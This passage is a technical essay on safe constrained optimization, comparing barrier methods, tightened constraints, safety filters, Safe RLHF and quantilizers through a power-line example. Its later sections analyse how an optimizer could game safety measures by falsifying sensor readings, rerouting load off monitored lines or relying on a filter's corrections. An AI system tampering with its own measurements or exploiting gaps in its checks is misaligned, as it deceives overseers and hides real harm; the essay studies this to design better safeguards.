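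This rule closely resembles a control barrier function sampled at intervals, with γT set to one half. The barrier term in the objective then determines where the search settles, and the step limit keeps the search safe until it gets there.

Noise makes the method more cautious. Suppose each measurement of h has a noise level σ, defined so that the error exceeds σ√ln(1/δ) with probability at most δ. For a total risk of 1% over 1,000 steps with one constraint, δ is 0.00001. If σ is 0.02, the controller subtracts about 0.068 from each measurement. A reading of 0.2 then counts as 0.132, but a reading of 0.05 counts as less than zero, so the controller can't move until it has measured again. Averaging 100 readings reduces the amount subtracted to about 0.007.

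Usmanova and colleagues prove that all the points in a run are safe with a chosen probability. If each step is safe with probability at least 1 − δ for each of m constraints, all T steps are safe with probability at least 1 − mTδ. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The operator knows a starting point some distance inside the limit.
- The objective and constraints are smooth, and the operator has bounds on their slopes and on how fast those slopes change.
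- Large measurement errors are very rare, as they are in a normal distribution.
- Near the edge, some direction leads away from all the nearby limits at once.

Under these assumptions, LB-SGD also keeps a guaranteed distance from the edge throughout the run. The distance is at least cμ, where

c = ½ · (l / (4L(2m + 1)))ᵐ

Here L is the largest slope of the objective or any constraint, and l is the slope at which the search can move away from all nearby limits at once. On the power line at a price of 1, L and l are both about 1, so c is 1/24. With a barrier weight of 0.1, the guaranteed distance is about 0.004, while the actual margin where the load settles is 0.1. At a price of 10, L is 10 and the guaranteed distance drops to about 0.0004, while the actual margin is 0.01.

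More constraints make the bound much weaker. With three constraints and l equal to L, the guaranteed distance is about 0.000002. This is enough to prove that the search converges, but too small to protect against an error in the limit.

Working near the edge also takes more data. The slope estimate gets noisier as the margin h shrinks, so the number of measurements per step must grow roughly as 1/h⁴. Halving the margin takes about 16 times as many measurements per step. For convex problems where only values can be measured, halving the allowed error in the final result takes about 64 times as many measurements in total, compared with about 8 times as many for the best comparable method for known constraints.

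### How LB-SGD compares

Usmanova and colleagues first compared LB-SGD with two methods that build a statistical model of the unknown functions. SafeOpt searches among points that its model predicts are safe, and LineBO does the same along one line at a time. On a simple problem with four variables, LB-SGD took 0.8 seconds on average, LineBO took 41 seconds, and a faster variant of SafeOpt took 213 seconds. On a different problem with 20 variables, LB-SGD took under 3 seconds and LineBO took over 17 minutes.

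LineBO had particular trouble when the best point was on the edge of the safe region. Near the edge, few directions both improve the objective and stay safe, and a randomly chosen line will probably miss them. LB-SGD turns back before it gets that close. With a looser limit that put the best point well inside the safe region, LineBO worked efficiently again. SafeOpt looks for the best point overall, while LB-SGD can stop at a local optimum.

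In these tests, the researchers repeatedly reduced the barrier weight, multiplying it by 0.7 every few steps in the four-variable problem. After 20 reductions, the weight was below 0.1% of its initial value. The search therefore ended near the constraint boundary, as it does in an ordinary interior-point solver.

A larger experiment used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. The policy received camera images and had about 588,000 parameters. The researchers trained it on an easy version with a large goal area, then switched to a harder version with a smaller one. They used three robots and five random seeds per robot.

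When the task changed, a Lagrangian method had to learn a new penalty coefficient, so its costs quickly rose above the limit. LB-SGD kept the average cost within the limit for all three robots. CPO, trained separately on each version, exceeded the limit with every robot, even after 10 million steps for two and 100 million for the third.

In exchange, LB-SGD had slightly lower final returns than the Lagrangian method. Usmanova and colleagues attribute the difference to limited exploration. A policy that can't risk exceeding the limit has fewer chances to find a better route.

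The result is good evidence that a barrier helps when a task changes, but the proof doesn't cover this experiment. The agent estimated its costs with a learned model of the environment, which can be wrong in a consistent direction, so the proof's assumptions about noise didn't hold. The limit also applied to expected cost, so a policy counted as safe if its average cost stayed below a threshold, even if the robot sometimes hit things.

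In practice, LB-SGD also replaces any very small or negative reading of h with a small positive number a, so that the slope doesn't become too large. This caps the multiplier implied by the barrier at μ/a, which is 5 when μ = 0.1 and a = 0.02. At a price of 10, the barrier can no longer reduce the load, and only the step limit keeps the line safe.

Ni and Kamgarpour, in *A Safe Exploration Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, extend LB-SGD to agents that learn directly from the real system, with no model or simulator. They again aim to satisfy the constraints throughout learning. Their analysis also assumes, roughly, that changing the policy's parameters always changes its behavior and that the policy is flexible enough to represent good improvements. The constraints still apply to expected totals.

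### A barrier that is flat inside the limit

Later methods have used the logarithm to help an agent recover from violations. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that an untrained network may violate the limit. Its method, CSAC-LB, uses a relaxed barrier whose last part is a straight line.

This smoothed barrier would still penalize a policy slightly for being close to the limit. Zhang and colleagues saw this as a drawback, because it could lead to a worse solution, and removed it. If e is the predicted cost minus the limit, their penalty at the setting they used is

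0, if e ≤ 0

−½ log(1 − e), if 0 < e ≤ 0.75

and beyond 0.75 it continues as a straight line with a slope of 2. Inside the limit, the penalty is as flat as a pass-fail constraint. The method therefore provides no incentive to keep a margin, despite its name.

On the power line, the result depends on the units. If the operator measures an overload in percentage points, the penalty rises by 50 per unit of load at the limit, so the load stays at exactly 1 at both prices. If the operator measures it as a fraction, the penalty initially rises by only 0.5 per unit, and the load goes to the physical maximum of 1.25 even at a price of 1.

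Zhang and colleagues tested CSAC-LB with five random seeds against three versions of soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm. The first used a fixed penalty of 30 for a violation, the second used a Lagrangian, and the third, WCSAC, used a limit on CVaR. In a Safety Gym navigation task, the fixed-penalty and CVaR agents violated the constraint less often, but only because they stayed where they started. The Lagrangian agent learned to reach the goal but then got worse. Violations had become so rare that its penalty coefficient fell close to zero, and the constraint stopped influencing its behavior. CSAC-LB learned a similarly good policy and did not get worse afterward.

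In another task, a simulated four-legged robot had to use as little energy as possible while staying within 20% of a target speed. CSAC-LB and two baselines learned to walk at a target of 0.375 m/s, but only CSAC-LB succeeded at 0.9 m/s. The fixed-penalty agent learned to fall over immediately, the Lagrangian agent stood still at both speeds, and some CVaR runs failed for numerical reasons.

The researchers then ran the policies on a real robot with no further training, and only the one trained with CSAC-LB could walk. It didn't accelerate as well as it had in simulation, because the simulator modeled the robot's rubber feet inaccurately. A safety margin is meant to allow for this kind of error. If walking slowly saves energy, the objective favors the lowest allowed speed, and a robot that is slower in reality than in simulation will fall below the limit.

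In a version published in 2025, Zhang and colleagues train two networks to predict the cost and use the higher prediction. This helps guard against errors in the estimate of h when the networks disagree, but if both underestimate the cost, the higher prediction is still too low.

### Faster recovery, same resting point

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) try to fix the slow reaction of Lagrangian methods. The penalty coefficient takes time to rise after a violation and to fall afterward, so the policy swings back and forth across the limit. Their method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), adds a temporary correction whenever the policy is over the limit.

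The size of the correction depends on how quickly the cost changes as the policy moves. If a policy's cost exceeds the limit by 0.1 and changes by 2 per unit of movement, the limit is about 0.05 units away. If the cost changes by only 0.5 per unit, the limit is about 0.2 units away and the policy needs a larger change. The method estimates this distance and aims to cover a chosen fraction of it, because the estimates are too noisy to cover the full distance in one step.

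Inside the limit, the correction is zero. Belouadah and colleagues prove that the new problem has the same solutions as the original, in the sense that the same points satisfy the first-order conditions. They regard this as an advantage because the method doesn't give up any reward to stay safe, but it also leaves no margin at a binding limit. On the power line, a controller trained this way would return from an overload more quickly and then settle at a load of 1.

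In navigation and walking tasks, they report faster recovery than with earlier Lagrangian and penalty methods, and higher returns among policies that meet the constraint. They also criticize penalty methods, among which they count Interior-point Policy Optimization, for needing carefully tuned coefficients. Liu and colleagues had called their own coefficient easy to tune. Both claims can be right, since tuning a coefficient by binary search is simple but slow if each trial takes hours of training.

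### Training behind a safety filter

A safety filter avoids some of these problems, but an agent trained with one may learn to rely on its corrections. A filter that uses projection replaces any proposed load above the limit with a load of 1. The agent then earns the same reward as if it had proposed 1, so it has no reason to stop proposing overloads.

The training reward is calculated from the corrected loads, so it can't show whether an agent depends on the filter. Researchers can test for this by training agents with and without the filter, then running each agent with the filter on and off. Without the filter, an agent that learned the limit itself will behave much the same, but one that relied on the filter will overload the line immediately.

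Designers can discourage reliance by charging the agent for corrections. Suppose the agent pays k for each unit by which its proposal exceeds 1, and its proposals again scatter evenly within 0.02 of its aim. Aiming slightly higher earns p on proposals below the limit and costs k on those above it. If q is the share of proposals above the limit, the agent stops raising its aim when

p(1 − q) = kq

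q = p / (p + k)

| Charge k per unit of correction | Proposals over the limit, p = 1 | Proposals over the limit, p = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 91% |
| 9 | 10% | 53% |
| 90 | 1% | 10% |

The penalty reduces reliance but doesn't eliminate it, and the same penalty works less well when power is worth more. This may help explain why a similar penalty helped the agents that Krasowski and colleagues tested.

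The penalty barely increases the safety margin. Even with a penalty of 90, the agent's loads lie between 0.96 and 1, all above the hot-day limit. To keep the line safe on a hot day, the designer would have to lower the filter's limit.

A policy's reliance on a safety filter matters most if the filter can fail or someone might remove it. For example, an operator who trains a policy behind a filter and later deploys it without one on cheaper hardware loses all the protection at once.

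### Language models

Developers can apply similar constraints when they fine-tune a language model. Safe RLHF, introduced in 2023, trains one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. It then uses a Lagrangian to maximize the average helpfulness score subject to a limit on the average harm score.

A response counts as harmful if its harm score is above zero and harmless if its score is below zero. If every response scores either 1 or −1, a limit of zero on the average allows up to half of all responses to be harmful. To allow at most 1%, the developer would have to require an average of at most −0.98. When scores vary more, the average can also meet the limit despite an extremely harmful response. For example, if 99 responses score −1 and one scores 50, the average is −0.49, which passes.

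The average score on test prompts is also only an estimate. A developer can require a high-confidence bound to meet the limit instead of the estimate itself, which works like a tightened constraint. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and the developer tests n randomly chosen prompts, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

√(2 ln(1/α) / n)

where α is the accepted chance of passing a model that should fail.

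| Test prompts | Models compared | Margin at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.077 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.123 |

The last row divides α by 100 to account for the search, as the grid planner's margin did. The prompts also have to be new to the model, or training may already have exploited the errors in their scores.

This margin shrinks as the developer tests more prompts, even if the harm scorer is no more accurate. If the scorer rates every response 0.1 too low, testing even a million prompts won't reveal the error, so the developer has to add a separate margin for it.

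A safety filter can also work on text as the model writes it. In CBF-LLM, a method that applies control barrier functions to language models, a scoring function h rates the text so far. The filter then removes any next token, a word or part of a word, that would make h fall too quickly. In its simplest form, the condition is

h(next) ≥ (1 − a) · h(now)

Here a is between 0 and 1 and corresponds to γT. If h is 0.8 and a is 0.25, the next token has to leave h at 0.6 or above. When a is 1, the filter allows any token that keeps h at or above 0, so it becomes an ordinary pass-fail test.

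As with the power line, this limits how fast the response can approach the boundary, but not how close it can get. After 20 tokens, h can fall from 0.8 to as low as 0.0025. The filter stops abrupt turns toward harmful text, which may give the model more chances to change direction, but a long response can still drift to the boundary.

The usual proof also requires that some token always meets the condition. A learned score doesn't guarantee this, so the filter needs a fallback, such as ending the response. The score must also be computed on unfinished sentences. "To poison someone" could begin a set of instructions or a sentence about the criminal penalty, so a filter that acts early will block some harmless text.

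### Distances that nobody records

Most of these experiments report the average return, the average cost, and whether the cost is below the limit. Belouadah and colleagues add three useful measures: how quickly a policy returns to safety, how much reward it keeps while returning, and how often it violates the constraint during training. All three describe what happens when a policy is over the limit. Two policies can recover equally quickly and violate the constraint equally often even if one settles just inside the limit and the other far inside it.

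The figures of 1 and 0.25 bombs are therefore unusually informative, but even they measure a margin in the average number of collisions. An agent that passes one millimetre from a bomb incurs zero cost, the same as one that stays on the other side of the square. The cost in Zhang and colleagues' navigation task also records only whether the agent collided with an obstacle.

A barrier on the collision cost makes collisions rarer. It may also lead the agent to keep more distance from obstacles, since an agent that moves imprecisely will sometimes hit what it passes closely. As its control improves, the agent has less reason to keep that distance and can take a tighter route without raising its expected cost.

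To test whether a barrier keeps an agent farther from obstacles, an experiment would have to record the distance to the nearest obstacle at every step and report the lowest values. Simulators already compute positions, so this would take little extra work. Researchers could then change the true limit after training, for example by making each obstacle slightly larger than the agent expects, and count how many trajectories fail. In the power line example, loads of 1 and 0.94 have the same number of recorded violations under the original limit, but only the load of 1 exceeds the limit when a hot day lowers it to 0.95.

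## Whether distance from the limit tracks real risk

Lowering a limit after training tests how well a system copes with a limit in the wrong place. Designers who pay for a margin usually hope that it makes the system safer in general. That hope rests on four premises:

1. The verified limit is somewhat wrong.
2. The danger from that error falls as h rises.
3. The margin stays large enough even when the optimizer would gain a lot by approaching the limit.
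4. The optimizer can't raise h without making the system safer.

If any of these is false, the margin may reduce performance without preventing harm.

### Limits that are already conservative

A supporter of formal proofs can reject the first premise by making the world model cautious enough. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to overapproximate where feasible, so that it covers every relevant effect the real system could have and possibly some it couldn't. For hard-to-predict things such as human behavior, they suggest listing possible behaviors without choosing among them, so the verifier has to prove safety for every one. They also discuss conservative specifications, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety.

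Suppose the power line's engineer doesn't know how heat affects the limit, and the model allows any limit from 0.9 to 1. The verifier has to show that the load is below all of them, so the verified limit becomes 0.9. The hot-day limit of 0.95 is higher than that, so an extra margin would cost money for no benefit.

But this is the same as a tightened constraint with a δ of 0.1. The load and the loss are identical, and the engineer has only recorded the caution in a different place. Recording it in the model lets a reviewer see what the engineer was unsure about and dispute the range. It also helps prevent double counting, where the engineer, the regulator and the software supplier each subtract 0.1 for the same heat and the load falls to 0.7.

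The range can be wrong, and critics doubt that anyone can justify one for complex systems. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that it would be very difficult to get models and starting data accurate enough for strong guarantees in the real world. Defenders reply that a bound requires less knowledge than a prediction. For example, an engineer can show that a temperature will stay under 50 degrees without knowing what it will be. This reply is good when a useful bound exists, but a bound loose enough to be certain may rule out every useful action.

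One critic has objected that monitoring a running system would be pointless if its guarantee were real. The monitors Dalrymple proposed are still sensible, but proposing them means accepting that the guarantee could fail.

Distance from the limit does not track real risk for some purely digital requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine that is provably impossible to log in to without the right credentials. A password is either right or wrong, so a pass-fail constraint describes the requirement exactly and a margin is meaningless.

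### Misplaced limits and missing limits

The second premise fails when harm depends on something that h doesn't measure. Suppose the power line feeds a transformer that the specification omits. The transformer overheats when the load's rises and falls add up to more than 1 unit per minute.

| Schedule | Smallest margin | Total movement per minute | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady load of 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | Safe |
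| Between 0.2 and 0.6, one move every 15 seconds | 0.4 | 1.6 | Overheats |
| Between 0.01 and 0.05, one move every 2 seconds | 0.95 | 1.2 | Overheats |

The schedule with the smallest margin is the only one that doesn't damage the transformer. A controller could cause the same damage at any margin below 1 by making the swings smaller and faster.

A larger δ doesn't help. The proof for tightened constraints requires h to overstate the true distance from harm by at most δ. If we measure the transformer's distance from harm as 1 minus the total movement, it is −0.2 in the last row, while h is at least 0.95. So δ would have to be at least 1.15, but h can't exceed 1 even at zero load, so no load would satisfy the tightened constraint.

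A logarithmic barrier slightly discourages large swings because its penalty rises faster near the limit. With a barrier weight of 0.1, a load that alternates evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 incurs an average penalty of 0.078, compared with 0.069 for a steady load of 0.5. But the average penalty is the same whether the load alternates once an hour or once a second.

A control barrier function limits how fast the load can rise, but not how fast it can fall. With γ equal to 1 per minute, a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 takes about 2.5 seconds. If the load then drops back in one second, the total movement, up and down, still averages about 1.4 per minute.

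The specification needs a second constraint function for the movement, which could have its own margin, but someone has to know about the transformer before they can add one. A margin on load protects against a load limit set at the wrong value, but not against a missing limit on something else.

A margin often protects against hazards nobody has listed. For example, a corroded joint might fail at a load of 0.96, and a margin of 0.05 would prevent this even if the engineers didn't know about the joint, because its danger rises with load. The premise therefore doesn't require a complete list of hazards, but it does require the unlisted ones to become less dangerous as h rises, which is difficult to check.

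Optimization can also make a missing limit more important. If people adjust the load a few times a day, the transformer never overheats. But if the price of power changes every two seconds, a controller that follows it could swing the load between 0 and 1 at each change, moving it a total of 30 units per minute. Capping the load at 0.9 reduces this total only to 27.

This happens in real systems too. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. Rowhammer, a well-known weakness of this kind, resembles the transformer because rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row of memory can change data in neighbouring rows, even though each access is allowed.

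### Prices and quantities

The third premise is about incentives. With a logarithmic barrier, the margin on the line is μ/p, so it shrinks as power becomes more valuable, while a tightened constraint keeps the margin fixed. Economists have made a similar comparison for pollution, between taxing emissions and capping them.

*Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman, considers a planner who has to regulate a producer without knowing its exact costs. The planner can order a quantity, or set a price and let the producer choose the quantity. With perfect information, either method can achieve the same result.

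For the power line, the quantity is the margin h. Its benefit is the harm it prevents, and its cost is the value of the load the operator gives up. Let B″ be the slope of the marginal benefit, which is negative because each extra unit of margin prevents less harm than the last. Let C″ be the slope of the marginal cost, which is positive, and let σ² be the variance of the planner's error about marginal cost. If the two errors are independent, the expected gain from using a price instead of a quantity is approximately

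Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

A price is better than a fixed quantity when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and worse when marginal benefit is steeper. A price lets the producer keep less margin when margin is expensive, which saves money, but if marginal benefit is steep, the extra harm outweighs the saving.

For example, suppose the best margin on average is 0.1, where marginal cost and marginal benefit both equal 1. Let C″ be 5, and let the true marginal cost be 0.4 above or below the estimate with equal probability. At a price of 1, the controller keeps a margin of 0.02 when the cost is high and 0.18 when it is low. On average, the price does better than a fixed margin of 0.1 by 0.0096 if B″ is −2, but worse by 0.016 if B″ is −10.

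A fixed price works especially badly when the marginal cost is nearly flat. Weitzman notes that even a small miscalculation then leads to far too much or far too little output. The objective px is an extreme case, since every unit of margin has the same marginal cost, p. This is why the weighted sum either shut the line down or overloaded it.

Now suppose the true limit is below the verified one by an unknown amount t, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to T. Each unit of overload does harm k, so the harm is zero until the load crosses the true limit and then rises steeply. Averaging over t gives, for margins between 0 and T,

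expected harm = k(T − h)² / (2T)

marginal benefit of margin = k(1 − h/T)

B″ = −k/T

A price is then better only if C″ is greater than k/T. If k is 20 and T is 0.1, k/T is 200, far above the C″ of 5, so a fixed margin is better. More uncertainty about the threshold flattens the marginal benefit, which favors a price. But T would have to be above 4 to reverse the result, and the line's entire rated capacity is 1. Weitzman's criterion therefore favors a fixed margin when crossing a roughly known threshold causes severe harm.

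This conclusion can be stronger when costs and benefits rise together, because a price then leads the producer to cut back just as the benefit is highest. The power line has this problem on hot afternoons. Uncertainty about the benefit alone doesn't affect the comparison.

A price does better when several controllers share one line and their costs vary independently, because some keep more margin when others keep less, so the total margin varies less. In the example with a B″ of −10, a price and a quantity perform equally well with two controllers, and the price is better with three or more, if the other figures stay the same. But if a heatwave raises everyone's costs at once, the controllers all cut their margins together and this advantage disappears.

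### A price that follows the harm

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, also challenge Weitzman's argument for quantities because it assumes a single fixed price per unit. A government could instead publish a schedule of charges equal to the expected harm at each level of pollution. Each firm would then weigh its own costs, which it knows better than the government does, against the harm it is likely to cause.

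They describe a quantity limit as a special case of such a schedule, where the charge is zero up to the limit and prohibitive beyond it. This is the indicator function we used for the pass-fail constraint. If the harm doesn't have this shape, a schedule that follows the harm does better. It also requires less information, because the best fixed price or quantity depends on the range of possible costs as well as on the harm.

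Kaplow (2010), in *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change*, applies this reasoning to carbon emissions, where each additional tonne is expected to do more damage than the last. Weitzman had acknowledged that a planner could use a full schedule, but he compared prices with quantities because both are simple and widely used.

A logarithmic barrier is already a schedule, since it charges μ/h for each unit of lost margin, but this charge ignores the harm. For the uncertain threshold above, the penalty should be k(T − h)²/(2T) for margins up to T and zero for larger ones. With the objective px, the margin is then

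h = T(1 − p/k), if p is at most k

| Method | Margin at p = 1 | Margin at p = 10 | Load under the half-load objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic barrier, μ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.415 |
| Tightened constraint, δ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm, T = 0.1, k = 20 | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm, T = 0.1, k = 200 | 0.0995 | 0.095 | 0.5 |

Unlike the logarithmic barrier, the harm-based penalty does not change the objective at half load. Its margin still shrinks as the price rises, but it shrinks less when the harm is more severe. With k = 200, the penalty works almost like a fixed margin of 0.1. So the third premise can hold for a penalty if the designer sets its strength according to the damage an overload would cause.

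This still doesn't guarantee safety. At a price of 10 and a k of 20, the margin is 0.05, so the line exceeds its true limit half the time. Under the penalty, that risk is worth taking, and an operator who disagrees would need a higher k. If the price rises above k, the penalty no longer keeps the load within even the verified limit, so the pass-fail constraint is still needed.

The approach also depends on a reasonable estimate of the harm. Kaplow and Shavell assume that harm and the cost of control are uncorrelated. They consider this assumption usually appropriate for pollution, but it fails on hot afternoons. They argue that when the two are correlated, a somewhat different schedule would still be better than a quantity limit. Weitzman notes that a price may also be at a serious disadvantage when a pass-fail test is cheap and continuous measurement is expensive. A designer who can't estimate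 the harm or measure h reliably has good reason to use a fixed margin.

### Raising the score without raising safety

The fourth premise fails if the optimizer can raise h without reducing the real risk. This can happen through selection, since a search over many options tends to find those whose h is too high by chance. The optimizer may also be able to influence how h is measured.

Suppose the controller can make the load sensor read too low by an amount b, perhaps by raising the load between readings. The reported value of h is then 1 − x + b. The table shows how much the controller would gain from the first small unit of false margin, ignoring any drawbacks of cheating.

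| Objective | Pass-fail constraint | Logarithmic barrier, μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize x | 1 | 1 |
| Maximize 10x | 10 | 10 |
| Minimize (x − 0.5)² | 0 | 0.17 |

When the objective pushes the load toward the limit, both methods give the same incentive to falsify the reading, equal to the multiplier for the pass-fail constraint and the implied multiplier for the barrier. When the limit doesn't bind, as when the objective favors half load, the controller already passes the pass-fail test and gains nothing from a false reading. Under the barrier, every increase in the reported h still lowers the penalty.

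If each unit of false margin lowers the controller's score by 0.1, the half-load controller under the barrier scores highest with an actual load of 0.45 and a reported load of zero. The line is in no danger at that moment, but the operator's false reading could hide a real overload later.

Once the reported h is high enough to pass a pass-fail test, inflating it further doesn't improve the verdict. Under a logarithmic barrier, inflating it further keeps lowering the penalty unless something limits the reported value. With a weight of 0.1, doubling the reported h lowers the penalty by about 0.07, whether h rises from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 10 to 20. A specification with a best attainable score avoids this optimization pressure.

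A controller can also raise h without falsifying anything, for example by sending some of the power through an old line that has no sensor. The load on the measured line would really fall, but the danger would move to the old line, which h doesn't cover.

Designers can respond by limiting the reward for extra margin. The harm-based penalty is zero once h reaches T, so the half-load controller gains nothing from false margin. At the limit, however, a controller that earns px still gains p for each unit of false margin.

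Designers can also protect the measurement. Dalrymple and colleagues propose sensors that detect tampering and then erase their private keys, the secret codes that prove a reading is genuine. These sensors would make some false readings harder to produce, but they wouldn't detect power on a line they don't monitor.

### Specifications that cover unlisted harms

Fixing a missing limit requires a broader specification or model. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the safety specification. But if the specification covers only load, the transformer's temperature isn't relevant to it, so a model could meet this requirement and still omit the transformer.

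The dispute over screening DNA sequences raises a similar problem. Defenders of formal guarantees suggest that a model could check each viral protein against each human cell-surface protein, instead of simulating a whole human body, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This test is conservative, as intended, because it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is far more pessimistic about this kind of biological modelling. It argues that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown and that the calculations would require quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art. The defenders are right that a bound is easier to prove than an exact prediction. But a check on every pair of proteins covers only the proteins on the list, so a missing protein creates the same problem as the missing transformer.

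A whitelist avoids part of this problem. In another proposal from the same debate, a DNA synthesizer makes only sequences that a biosafety board has approved, so nobody has to predict every way an unapproved sequence could do harm.

For the power line, operators could allow only patterns of load that the line has already carried safely. If the total movement has never exceeded 0.2 per minute, this whitelist would protect the transformer even if the operators didn't know the transformer existed. But it would also rule out new patterns, including the better ones the operators wanted the optimizer to find.

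Defenders also consider formal guarantees suitable only for well-understood systems such as electrical grids, not for chatbots. A critic replies that supporters use these narrow domains to show that guarantees are feasible, then use the dangers of general AI to show that they are important. This is a fair criticism of the broader case. The transformer example also shows that understanding a domain isn't enough, because engineers know how transformers overheat and can still leave one out of a specification.

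### Milder optimization

Another way to reduce the danger is to change how hard the system optimizes. In the strawberry example, the commenter expected a milder form of optimization that would neither keep improving a score nor simply stop at a good-enough level. The commenter also thought that if this was possible, researchers should be able to demonstrate it in a small example.

SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximize an objective, gives agents target ranges called aspirations. For example, an agent managing the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. A range is usually easier to reach than a maximum, so the agent has some freedom in how to reach it, and designers can use that freedom to favor safer actions.

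Suppose the power line's controller has to keep the load between 0.7 and 0.8, and otherwise changes it as little as possible. If the load starts at 0.72, it stays there, so the margin is 0.28 at every price. The transformer is safe because the load doesn't swing, which depends as much on minimizing changes as on the range. A controller with the same range that didn't minimize changes could move the load between 0.7 and 0.8 every two seconds, for a total movement of 3 units per minute.

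SatisfIA distinguishes this from satisficing, where an agent increases an objective only until it reaches a certain level. A satisficer that needs a score of 0.8p would raise the load to 0.8 and stop. The project objects that satisficing still relies on an objective function, whose loopholes an agent can exploit. But a range also relies on a measure. A controller with a false sensor reading could keep the reported load at 0.75 while the actual load was 1.05. The range removes the reason to push further, but someone still has to make sure the reading is accurate.

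A quantilizer is a milder optimizer that picks at random from the best options in a set of ordinary ones. Suppose operators rank ordinary load schedules by value and pick at random from the top 10%. If one ordinary schedule in 10,000 would overheat the transformer, the chance of picking such a schedule is at most one in 1,000, because even if every harmful schedule is in the top 10%, their share there is only ten times their share of all ordinary schedules. A maximizer has no such bound, because the best schedule might be harmful.

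The bound holds even if nobody knows about the transformer, so it covers a missing limit that no margin on load could cover. It weakens as selection gets stricter, and choosing from the top 0.1% would allow a 10% chance of harm. It also depends on the ordinary schedules being safe. If half of them exceed a load of 0.95 because most days are mild, the bound is useless on a hot day, and the operators still need a margin of 0.05.
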